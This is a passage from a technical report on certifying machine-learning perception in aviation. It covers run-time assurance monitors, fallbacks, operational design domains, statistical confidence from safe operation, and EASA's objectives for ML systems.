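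There may be no time for that during a landing, because an airliner at 70 metres per second travels 2.1 km in 30 seconds and Daedalean's operating limits cover only about 3.1 km of the approach. A simpler rule is to allow no restart until the next approach. A taxiing aircraft, however, can slow down and wait.

The system should also identify what triggered the alarm. If the aircraft strayed to one side, returning to the cone removes the cause, but a smeared lens stays smeared even if the alarm stops. The positioning software smooths its results over time, so it has to discard the data it received while the assumption did not hold before the accuracy claim can apply again.

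### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is an architecture for switching between an unproven function and a trusted one. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to the Simplex architecture. Seto and colleagues proposed Simplex in 1998 for upgrading control systems while they run, and Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001. In Simplex, a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify operates the system, and a simpler, verified controller is ready to take over.

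The standards organisation ASTM International turned the idea into a standard for drones in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) surrounds an unproven "complex function", such as a neural network, with four trusted components:

- An input manager checks incoming data for consistency before the other components use it.
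- A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both.
- A recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state after the monitor rejects the complex function. A person may fill this role.
- A switch passes on the output of whichever function the monitor selects.

Designers set two limits, the predefined bounds and a trigger threshold inside them. The aircraft must never exceed the bounds, and any violation counts as a failure of the whole system. The monitor switches to the recovery function when the aircraft crosses the threshold. The gap between the two limits must leave enough time for the alarm and the recovery.

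The standard also requires that, at every point where the complex function may operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, Nagarajan and colleagues say, the designers must build it or forbid operation there. For example, a network that works well in light rain must not be used in those conditions if nothing can take over from it. The trusted components must also meet the assurance level that the safety assessment calls for, so protecting a level A function requires a level A monitor.

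The ASTM standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative to conventional development assurance for the complex function. Guillaume Brat and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center disagree, and in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023) they recommend keeping the assurance obligations on the complex function even when a monitor watches it, as a further layer of defence.

The risk budget supports them for perception, because the monitor catches exits from the domain but not mistakes on images inside it. If less careful development raised the hazard rate inside the domain from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ per approach, the total risk would rise about 80-fold with the same monitor.

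A monitor is also harder to build for perception. An autopilot's monitor can measure speed and bank angle with ordinary instruments, but a runway detector's monitor needs some other way to locate the runway. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that many monitors for detecting unfamiliar images are themselves machine-learned. Such a monitor needs a safety argument much like the one for the network it checks.

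### A version for taxiing aircraft

The avionics company Collins Aerospace built this architecture around a neural network that, like TaxiNet, steers an aircraft along a centreline using camera images. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes four monitors, three of which estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network.

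| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the velocity from GPS over time | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations from the last good estimate | When the other two are unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | Lets the aircraft recover after slowing or stopping |

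One program selects the monitor with the highest confidence. Another compares the limits with the aircraft's current position and with where it would stop if it braked now, then commands "normal", "slow" or "halt". The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. The proofs cover the selection logic but not the accuracy of the sensors.

The "slow" command avoids unnecessary stops on a runway. It gives the network more time to improve its estimate and the monitors more time to reduce their uncertainty, and it shortens the stopping distance. For example, an aircraft that taxis at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it points 5° away from the centreline, it drifts 2.2 metres sideways while braking. At half the speed, it needs about 6 metres to stop and drifts about half a metre.

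The confidence monitor's role is suitably limited, because if it wrongly accepts an image, it returns control to a network that the other monitors are still monitoring.

The team deliberately tested the system with badly trained networks. At four in the afternoon they ran a network trained only on morning images, and at noon they ran one trained only on afternoon images. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations show that the mechanism can work, but estimating its reliability would require many independent runs.

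Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS gives an independent position and an aircraft on the ground can stop. A camera that checks whether people are on a landing site has no simple substitute, and an aeroplane on approach cannot stop.

### Where a lookup table can catch every error

For a few learned functions, developers can list every input on which the network is wrong and store the correct outputs in a lookup table, called a safety net. At run time, the software checks the table first and uses the network only if the input is not there.

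Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical advice. Each system replaces a large table of correct advice, so the team could compare the networks' answers with the correct ones at every grid point in that table. Sizes in the report's table are in mebibytes (MiB, just over a million bytes).

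| System | Grid points | Share the networks get right | Size of networks | Size of lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

A table-only version of the full collision-avoidance system needs at least 4,096 MiB of memory, more than current avionics computers have. Systems that combine a neural network with a lookup table fit on these computers. They also agree with the correct table at every grid point, no matter how poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the lookup table longer.

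The guarantee holds only at the grid points. Real encounters fall between them, and the software rounds each one to the nearest point, so its advice there is not guaranteed. Christensen and colleagues leave extending the proof to continuous ranges for later work. The grid also has its own assumptions. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so if the other aircraft flies at 300, the system gives advice for a different encounter. A safety net removes the network's errors inside the domain but does not protect against encounters outside it.

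Developers cannot build a safety net for a camera because there are too many possible images and no table of correct answers for them, only the labels that people or simulators attach to some. Even the small version of TaxiNet, which uses grey images of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 brightness levels, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible images.

### Does the fallback work in the conditions that trigger it?

A fallback has its own operating conditions, which must include whatever caused the exit from the main function's operational design domain. Brat and Pai set out three requirements that apply here. The conditions designers assumed for the fallback must match those in which the aircraft will use it. Whatever disables the main function must not also disable the fallback. The fallback must be safe from any state the aircraft could be in when the monitor activates it.

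The table applies these tests to three fallbacks for a runway detector.

| What caused the exit or alarm | Go-around | Another navigation source | Pilot lands by eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | Works | Works if available | Fails in the same haze |
| Low sun | Works | Works if available | Glare may affect the pilot too |
| Dirty lens | Works | Works if available | Works |
| Satellite jamming | Works if the crew can fly the climb without satellites | Satellite guidance fails, but a radio landing system works | Works in good visibility |
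| Gust pushes the aircraft off the approach path | Works if there is enough height | May be too late to rejoin the path | Depends on the height |

The go-around has the widest domain because the aircraft can climb away without seeing the runway. But it only postpones the landing. If haze covers the whole region, the next approach will also end in a go-around, so the safety case also has to cover fuel and a second airport. A drone with little battery left may have no safe go-around at all.

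Falling back on another navigation source works best when the problem is visual, but that source may be unavailable where the camera is most useful. At an airport without radio equipment, satellite guidance may be the only alternative, and jamming could both set off the landing-cone monitor's alarm and disable the satellite guidance.

Daedalean's sunset flight showed that the pilot can serve as a fallback at dusk, but the pilot is a weaker fallback in haze. Pilots may also respond differently than designers assume, as they did in the 737 MAX accidents.

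Sometimes a fallback is possible after a failure only if the aircraft was already flying in a way that allowed for it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that always plans two paths, one for normal operation and one for use if perception fails. In a simulated drone landing, the controller aborted safely and flew into open space. In another simulation, it slowed down and kept one safe area within reach until it had found a path to the next. Both simulations used a perfect monitor, so the results do not cover missed or late alarms.

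### How much height does a late alarm cost?

A two-second alarm delay costs an airliner about 7 metres of height and 140 metres of distance, if it flies at 70 metres per second down a 3° slope and so descends about 3.7 metres each second. The aircraft then loses more height while somebody or something reacts, and more again while it stops descending:

$$h = v_s\,(t_a + t_r) + \frac{v_s^2}{2a}$$

$v_s$ is the rate of descent, $t_a$ the alarm delay, $t_r$ the reaction time, and $a$ the upward acceleration during the pull-up. The table uses an assumed acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, about a tenth of gravity. The reaction times, half a second for an automatic go-around and five seconds for a pilot, are illustrative.

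| Stage | Automatic go-around | Pilot go-around |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm delay of 2 s | 7.3 m | 7.3 m |
| Reaction | 1.8 m | 18.3 m |
| Stopping the descent | 6.7 m | 6.7 m |
| Total height lost | 16 m (52 ft) | 32 m (106 ft) |
| Distance flown | 430 m | 750 m |

If the monitor instead takes nine seconds to collect three independent images, a go-around flown by a pilot loses 58 metres (190 feet) of altitude, nearly all of the 200-foot minimum decision height.

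Suppose designers want the aircraft to stay at least 10 metres above the runway during a go-around. Given the figures in the table, an exit must begin at or above 26 metres if the go-around is automatic and 42 metres if a pilot flies it. Under the coverage rule, the designers must either end the network's domain at the relevant height and let the pilot land by eye, or provide a fallback that completes the landing from below it.

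An inertial system could guide the aircraft for a few seconds after the perception system leaves its operational design domain. From 16 metres, the aircraft reaches the ground in a little over four seconds and flies about 300 metres. An error of half a degree in its direction would move it less than 3 metres sideways, which is acceptable on a runway 45 metres wide. This works only if the position estimate was right when the exit began. If the monitor took two seconds to notice an error, that error may already have affected the estimate, so the inertial system should start from the last estimate made before the exit, not the latest one.

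### Updating confidence during the flight

The scoped claims described so far change only when a condition crosses a limit. A dynamic assurance case goes further by updating confidence in parts of the safety argument while the system operates. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Asaadi, Denney and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a general framework for autonomous systems with learned components.

The companion study, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), applies the calculation to one claim, that a taxiing drone is within 2 metres of the runway centreline. Its model divides the runway's width into nine bands and calculates the probability that the drone is in each one, using the drone's previous position, the network's estimates, the camera image and a monitor for unfamiliar images. The model also predicts two seconds ahead, roughly the time the drone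 would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The team and its industrial partner chose that figure to keep the aircraft from leaving the runway without making it stop too often. The software turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

The team compared the model with the network's own position estimates in a flight simulator, in conditions that neither had met in development.

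| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Violations caught: network / model | Safe positions recognised: network / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 100% / 80% |
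| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 100% / 98% |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for the method. The network almost never detected that the aircraft had strayed, while the model detected nearly every case but also rejected a fifth of the safe positions. In the last row, however, the model still missed one violation in five, and Asaadi and colleagues call their validation "admittedly not exhaustive". They also leave the reliability of the model's own software to future work.

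The 30% threshold can also fail when the model's inputs are unlike its training data. Asaadi and colleagues chose a type of model that spreads its probabilities evenly in that case. Seven of the nine bands lie within 2 metres of the centreline, so an even spread gives only a 22% chance of being outside that limit. This is below the threshold, so the aircraft would not stop unless something else in the model raised the figure.

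### Objections to changing the argument in operation

A scoped safety claim need not change when the aircraft leaves its operational design domain, because the argument already covers what happens next. The claim therefore avoids a common objection in that case. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) record the objection in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, where they compare dynamic with conventional assurance: if operation forces a change in the argument, the argument was invalid from the start. This is a fair criticism of an argument that promised accuracy everywhere. Asaadi and colleagues also distinguish numbers for the aircraft's own use, which can change during a mission, from the written argument, which has to convince people and should change only between missions.

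Another objection concerns how much a record without violations proves. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Herd and Heinemann raise confidence in a claim while a system runs without any, and cut it promptly after a violation. They preferred a fast response to an exact statistical update, and tested the method on a simulated driving function that detects construction cones.

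That asymmetry is cautious, but confidence can still rise for the wrong reason. A thousand uneventful approaches in clear weather provide no evidence about performance in haze, and a flight can look uneventful because the monitor missed a domain exit. Assessing rare hazards also takes far more flight experience than one aircraft can collect.

Records from a whole fleet are more useful for checking the assumptions in the risk budget. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes linking safety measurements to the risk model in the safety case. Suppose the developers assumed one domain exit per 1,000 approaches, but the fleet records 30 in 10,000. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the risk per approach rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The developers would then have to reduce exits, improve the monitor or limit where the function operates.

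The monitor's log contains only the exits from the operational design domain that it detected, so the true number is higher. Brat and Pai recommend recording monitoring data for analysis after the flight. Engineers can then compare the network's output with the landing path and the weather reports, and look for exits that raised no alarm.

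## What happens when a condition that matters was never listed?

A safety case can deal with a domain exit only if somebody listed the condition that failed. If nobody did, no monitor checks for it and the crew believes the aircraft is inside its domain. Kaakai and colleagues call inputs from unlisted conditions novelties, like the unusually warm air in their take-off example.

Developers can measure the effect of an unlisted condition without knowing about it. Suppose the aircraft's own shadow makes a runway detector fail on one approach in 100, and nobody listed shadows. If crews test the detector on 300 approaches drawn at random from ordinary service, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Developers would never see this failure in a simulator with shadows switched off. Random sampling protects against unlisted conditions as long as service stays the same. Developers who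 choose tests to fill a coverage table lose that protection for any condition the table leaves out.

### Do people and networks depend on the same conditions?

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that the problem goes beyond occasional omissions. Engineers build a physical component for a known range of conditions, such as temperature, and a simple sensor can detect when conditions leave that range. A human operator understands the conditions in much the same way as the designers did. A neural network receives arrays of numbers and has no such understanding. People list fog and rain because these make it hard for people to see, but a network might work well in fog and fail on something no person would notice. In one of their examples, the object detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus.

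Ryan and McDermid conclude that relying too heavily on a human-centred domain gives false confidence. In their view, tighter definitions, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes". Some aviation evidence supports them. TaxiNet failed on clear afternoons, which pilots would call good conditions. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested was wrong about as often inside its landing cone as outside it.

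An alternative is to study the trained model and work out its actual domain. Developers would still design the model from a human-written description of the domain. They would then probe the model for gaps, describe each gap in terms that safety analysts can use, and ask whether another part of the system could cover it. They would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and nothing else could cover it, because a retrained model may have different gaps. Monitors would watch for conditions in which the model performs poorly, whether or not people find them difficult.

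Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is and expect the translation to be hard. Parts of it already exist, such as the simulations that exposed TaxiNet's trouble with shadows and the work by Valentin and colleagues on patterns inside a runway network. But people chose which parameters to vary in those simulations, and a person had to notice the shadow. Probing a model also depends on someone thinking of what to vary.

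The usual defence of explicit domains is that the rest of development depends on them. *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (2024), a paper on automated driving, argues that developers must define the domain completely and consistently because requirements, tests and the safety case all build on it. Nobody can prove that a list of conditions is complete, which is a valid objection to that demand but not a reason to do without a list. Developers need one to decide which images to collect and to tell pilots when to switch the function off, and Ryan and McDermid start from one too. A written list also makes omissions easier to find, because an error in conditions that the list treats as normal suggests that something is missing from it.

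### Has this happened in flight?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a crewed aircraft in service whose machine-learning perception failed because of an unforeseen condition. The clearest flight-test examples are still Daedalean's from 2021, which include its system tracking a river with two bridges as a runway.

More recent cases involve delivery drones, though the causes are unclear. On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, workers had put the crane up between 07:30 and 08:00 that morning. The first drone struck it at 09:49, and the second arrived while the operator was still dealing with the first. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) suggests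 that either the drones' obstacle-avoidance system failed or preflight planning did not account for the crane.

On 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable while taking off from a garden near Detroit and crashed onto a garage. Amazon says the drone's perception system can avoid obstacles missing from satellite images, such as clotheslines, according to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. The FAA is investigating. Nobody was hurt in either accident, and no public report names a learned component as the cause. The accidents show how quickly surroundings can change after mapping, and that several aircraft in a row can hit the same unforeseen obstacle.

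### Can a domain be too narrow?

A developer who worries about unlisted conditions can shrink the domain until few are likely to remain. The objection then is that the safety claim is true but rarely applies. Suppose a function needs daylight, clear weather and an airport with a single runway. If 60% of flights arrive in daylight and half of those in clear weather (both invented figures), and single-runway airports handle 20% of traffic, the claim covers about 6% of landings.

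A narrow domain has advantages, however. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) compares self-driving cars for the general public with vehicles that do one well-understood task in a mine or factory. The simpler setting makes the vehicle easier to develop and assess, and its operators have less reason to keep changing it. A narrow domain can therefore be a sensible first step if the developer publishes both the failure rate inside the domain and the share of intended flights the domain covers.

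Tight limits can also add risk, because an aircraft crosses them more often and the monitor misses some of those crossings. The added risk is small if the network usually still works just beyond the limits, which is likely when they are very conservative.

The more serious form of the objection is that a person or a monitor becomes responsible for checking each excluded condition. After the crane collisions, Amazon said its drones and their technology had not been at fault, but it added visual inspections of the landscape for obstacles such as cranes. DroneXL questions whether these inspections are adequate for a drone designed to detect obstacles by itself.

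Making a person responsible for monitoring a condition is reasonable if that person can observe it in time and somebody checks that they do. A pilot can judge whether it is daylight, but can't tell whether a shadow is about to enter the network's image. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) shows how the checking can lapse. Its example is the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, which involved TCAS, the system that warns airliner pilots of a coming collision and tells them to climb or descend.

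The designers of TCAS assumed that pilots would follow its advice even when an air traffic controller told them otherwise, and that airlines would train them to do so. One of the airlines had not trained its pilots this way for a long time. The control centre was also supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not had two at night. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking the training, or whoever was responsible was not doing it.

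### How do engineers find the missing condition?

An aircraft meets far more conditions in service than in testing. Amazon says it flies nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day, so a condition that arises once in a million deliveries would turn up about twice a year, though somebody would still have to recognise it.

Comparing logs from several monitors can help engineers find a condition that was never listed. When the familiarity monitor repeatedly raises alarms but the operating-condition monitor raises none, the images are unlike the training data even though every listed condition holds. Engineers can then look for what those images have in common.

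Errors inside the domain are more direct evidence that a condition is missing from the list. Engineers can sort the errors they find in flight records by airport, season, time of day or camera. Suppose tests led them to expect one error per 1,000 approaches, and one of 40 airports records four errors in 500 approaches. Chance alone would produce four or more errors at a given airport about 0.2% of the time, but with 40 airports there is a 7% chance that at least one would show such a cluster. The cluster is a good reason to fly more approaches there, which can confirm or refute the suspicion that the airport has a higher error rate.

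According to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, the FAA requires drone operators to report events that cause serious injury or more than $500 in damage to property other than the drone. A drone that misses a cable by a few centimetres need not appear in any public record, although the near miss could reveal the same missing condition as a crash.

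Leveson proposes looking for trouble earlier by treating the assumptions behind a design as warning signs. She borrows several terms from military planning, and the table applies them to a runway detector.

| Term | Meaning | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping action | A measure that keeps an assumption true | Airports repaint their threshold stripes on a fixed schedule |
| Hedging action | Preparation in case the assumption fails | Crews practise go-arounds with the detector's alerts sounding |
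| Signpost | A foreseeable change that triggers a planned response | An airport announces a wider runway, and engineers update the database and retest |
| Assumption checking | Looking during operation for assumptions that no longer hold | Engineers compare a sample of each month's flights with the domain |

For each warning sign, the developers record the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if it has failed. Leveson did much of this for TCAS. Its designers assumed, for example, that two aircraft would never approach each other horizontally at more than 1,200 knots, because commercial aircraft fly at up to 600. They also assumed a maximum traffic density for the following 20 years. If new aircraft or busier airspace broke either assumption, developers would have to redo the calculations that depend on it.

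Leveson asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She advises against ranking assumptions by estimated probability, because such estimates are often badly wrong. Before the Boeing 787 entered service, the assumed rate of battery failure was one in 10 million flight hours, but two failures occurred in the first 52,000.

The method works best for assumptions that somebody has written down, but a structured search can also find new ones. Leveson reports that a related method produced 43 warning signs for a drinking-water plant. The staff had not been using 37 of them, and the plant adopted 14. She also wants a review of the whole safety process whenever a hazard occurs that engineers thought they had prevented. For a runway detector, this would mean fixing the individual error and also asking why the list of conditions missed its cause.

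### What does a change to the domain require?

Once engineers have identified a missing condition, they can exclude it from the domain or extend the evidence to cover it.

| Change | New data | New tests | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the condition | None for the network | Whether a monitor or person can enforce the limit, and whether the fallback works there | Valid for the remaining conditions, but the average error rate needs recalculating |
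| Include it and keep the same network | Test images with the condition | The new condition, alone and combined with the others | Valid for the old conditions |
| Include it and retrain | Separate images for training and for testing | The whole domain again | Apply to the old network only |

Excluding the condition is the quickest option, because an operator can immediately suspend the function at the affected airports. Retraining takes the most work, because improving performance in one place can reduce it elsewhere, as happened when Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet with extra images of the runway crossing. Developers can easily test the new network on their stored test images, but if they studied the failures in those images to decide what to add to the training set, the images no longer give an independent test.

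Adding a parameter also means labeling every existing image with the new condition, which may be impossible if nobody recorded it when the image was taken. It also multiplies the number of cells that the test data have to cover.

The developer must also obtain approval for the change. In Europe and the United States, a change that appreciably affects an approved product's reliability or operational characteristics is classified as major and receives a fuller review than a minor one. Extending the domain would probably count as major.

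### What is a safe record worth?

Bishop and colleagues calculate how far a clean record supports a claim about the future. Their method starts with the probability $P_p$ that the function has no dangerous fault at all, judged from its development and testing. Suppose that it then completes a number of approaches without a mishap, and that the operator plans $k$ times as many. The probability that all of these will also be free of mishaps is at least the smallest value, over all $y$ between 0 and 1, of

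$$\frac{P_p + (1-P_p)\,y^{\,1+k}}{P_p + (1-P_p)\,y}$$

$y$ is the chance that a faulty function would have completed all past approaches without failing. If $y$ is close to 0, the clean record practically rules the fault out. If it is close to 1, the fault is triggered so rarely that it hardly matters. The most dangerous faults lie in between, and the method assumes the worst one. The table shows how many more approaches a clean record of 1,000 supports with 95% confidence.

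| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Further approaches supported |
|---|---|
| 93% | 10,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 7% | 40 |

A neural network that sometimes misplaces the runway has faults, so any prior confidence that the system is fault-free would have to apply to the complete function, including its monitors and fallback. Bishop and colleagues think that high prior confidence is plausible only for simple systems, such as a well-verified safety monitor in a controlled setting. They also outline a version of the argument that allows a very small failure rate. A single mishap destroys the confidence built up from the operating record.

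The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues warn, for instance, against using a record from summer to predict winter. When the mix of conditions changes, developers can recalculate the failure bound with a formula from Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. After tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate is approximately

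$$3 \times \max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tests in condition $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of future approaches in that condition. The numbers in their worked example suit a runway detector that moves to a new group of airports, if each class in it stands for a type of surroundings.

| Surroundings | Failure-free test approaches | Share at the first airports | Share at the new airports | $3p_i/n_i$ at the new airports |
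|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.08% |
| City | 720 | 24% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Forest | 540 | 18% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Coast | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Desert | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |

The 3,000 approaches support a failure rate below 0.1% at the first airports. At the new ones, the bound is 5.1% by the formula, or 4.0% by an exact calculation, which is 40 times the bound at the first airports. The network has not changed and has never failed, but one approach in ten now takes place in the desert, where its six successful approaches are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

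Another 300 failure-free desert approaches would bring the bound back to 0.1%. If the operator does not know which surroundings will become more common, 300 extra failure-free approaches in each of the five classes, or 1,500 in total, would keep the bound at 0.1% as long as no class's share grows by more than ten percentage points.

The repair works only if the developer listed the surroundings as a condition. A developer who had never thought of desert as a separate condition would have seen 3,000 approaches without a failure and applied the 0.1% figure to the new airports.

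An operating record from an old environment can count for more if there is good reason to think the new environment is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 90% confidence that summer is at least as safe, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

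The exact form of that belief matters. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes a case in which more success in the old situation eventually lowers the guaranteed confidence in the new one. The safer the old situation is shown to be, the harder it is for the new one to match it, so doubt about whether it does matters more. The winter example assumes the same form of belief, so its gain may not last as the winter record grows.

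The reversal disappears if the assessor can argue that the new situation is probably no worse than the old one, however safe the old one turns out to be. Even then, if the assessor has 90% confidence in that argument and no experience of the new situation, the guaranteed confidence approaches 90% as the old record grows but never exceeds it. For the runway detector, an assessor could hardly argue that desert airports are no worse when the network has seen almost no desert, so the operator would still need the 300 extra approaches.

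## What do aviation regulators and standards ask for?

As of December 2026, a company seeking approval for a runway detector can find detailed guidance on describing the detector's operational design domain. But neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appears to have adopted binding rules specifically for machine learning. Broader aviation law still applies, but it does not cover how to show that a neural network complies with it. EASA, the FAA and two standards bodies are developing ways to show this, at different speeds.

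### EASA's objectives for the domain

The most detailed list of objectives is in EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024. EASA calls these objectives usable but not definitive, and offers them to applicants until formal rules exist. They can still bind an individual company, because EASA can impose a special condition on a product with a novel feature that existing rules do not cover. EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

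The table lists the objectives that concern the domain most directly, with invented answers for a runway detector.

| Objective | What the applicant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CO-04 | Describes how people will use the system and defines the OD, with its limitations and assumptions | Crews use the guidance by day and go around if it stops |
| DA-03 | Lists the parameters of the ODD and traces them to the OD | "Visibility" in the OD leads to a range of image contrast in the ODD |
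| DA-04 | Sets requirements for the data, such as origin, accuracy, completeness and independence | People mark runway corners to within one pixel |
| DA-07 | Validates these requirements | Pilots and engineers review the list of conditions |
| DA-08, DA-09 | Passes any requirement that arose during development to the system and safety engineers | "Clear daylight only", because the image generator cannot show rain |
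| DM-01, DM-07 | Collects data to match the domain and verifies them | Engineers count approaches by distance, season and sun angle |
| LM-04, LM-14 | Bounds the error on unseen data and checks the bound on the test set | The bound on missed runways holds on new airports |
| LM-12, LM-13 | Verifies stability across the whole domain and robustness in adverse conditions | Testers add sensor noise at the edges of the landing cone |
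| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Enables the system to monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence | The system checks position, brightness and predicted uncertainty |
| EXP-08 | Records the results of that monitoring | Engineers can review each alarm after the flight |

Under CO-04, applicants should also describe scenarios in which the system does not perform as expected, so they have to consider domain exits before they collect any data. Cappi and colleagues recommend reporting each new restriction to the people responsible for the whole system, and DA-08 and DA-09 formalise this practice.

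For DA-07, EASA expects specialists to check whether the domain's parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete, including conditions described in words, such as weather. This review could catch a forgotten season or a missing wind limit, but it is less likely to catch a condition that people do not notice, such as the moving shadow that confused TaxiNet. EASA also wants developers to look for novelties while training the model, which gives them a second chance to find such conditions.

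### How much data is enough for EASA?

EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each, though the work this takes grows quickly with the number of parameters. It does not set a minimum number of points per box or a required share of filled boxes. Based on early results from the MLEAP project, it says that applicants must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and extensive expert judgement.

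Another suggestion is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a data set varies most so that the data can be plotted along two or three of them. A gap in the plot may point to missing conditions. But reducing thousands of pixel values to two or three numbers can hide gaps, so a plot without them is weak evidence that a runway data set is complete.

To check whether data are representative, applicants can use standard statistical tests on simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. EASA warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It also describes a function that estimates the probability that a whole data set came from the domain. Applicants would have to show that the function gives high values for sets from inside the domain and low values for sets from outside. EASA wants applicants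 to fix their criteria before choosing a technique, so that they do not pick whichever one makes their data look most representative.

For safety-related uses, the independence rule says that the test set may not share any data point with the training or validation sets. Two photographs taken a sixth of a second apart are different data points, so an applicant could satisfy the rule's wording with test images from the training flights. Daedalean's median error on such images was less than a tenth of its error on new runways. EASA says that independence requirements should become stricter for more critical functions, and an assessor could reasonably ask for separate runways or at least separate flights.

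LM-04 asks for a numerical bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error measured in development and the error in service. One classical bound depends on the number of training examples $n$ and on $d$, a measure of how complex the type of model is:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the bound is wrong. If $d$ is one million, which is modest for a neural network, bringing the gap below one percentage point takes about 124 billion independent images. Daedalean's camera records six images a second, so it would need more than 650 years to record that many. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large models, and accepts bounds calculated from test results instead, as in the argument by Balduzzi and colleagues.

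### What EASA wants the aircraft to monitor and record

Under EXP-05, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". An aircraft can check a range on each approach, for example by comparing the sun's height with the limit, but it cannot check a distribution from a single approach. When the operator in the earlier example expands to desert airports, each approach is within every limit, but the mix of approaches no longer matches the mix in the tests.

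The operator could notice the change from fleet records, since about ten of its next 100 approaches would be in the desert and the developers expected fewer than one. EASA's objectives on recording therefore matter as much to the claim as the monitor on board. EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data:

- The operator checks that its crews use the system safely. Operators of some large aeroplanes already have to run flight data monitoring programmes that could include this.
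- The applicant looks for drift, meaning a change in the inputs compared with the original assumptions about the domain.
- Accident investigators reconstruct what happened, using recorders built to survive a crash.

Applicants don't need a crash-protected recorder for the first two uses, which makes it easier to store more data. Engineers would need image samples as well as an alarm log to find a condition that nobody listed.

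### The link to the EU's AI Act

EASA's proposed rules follow from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article on data requires developers to take account of the geographical and functional setting in which people will use the system, which for a runway detector comes close to requiring a written operational design domain.

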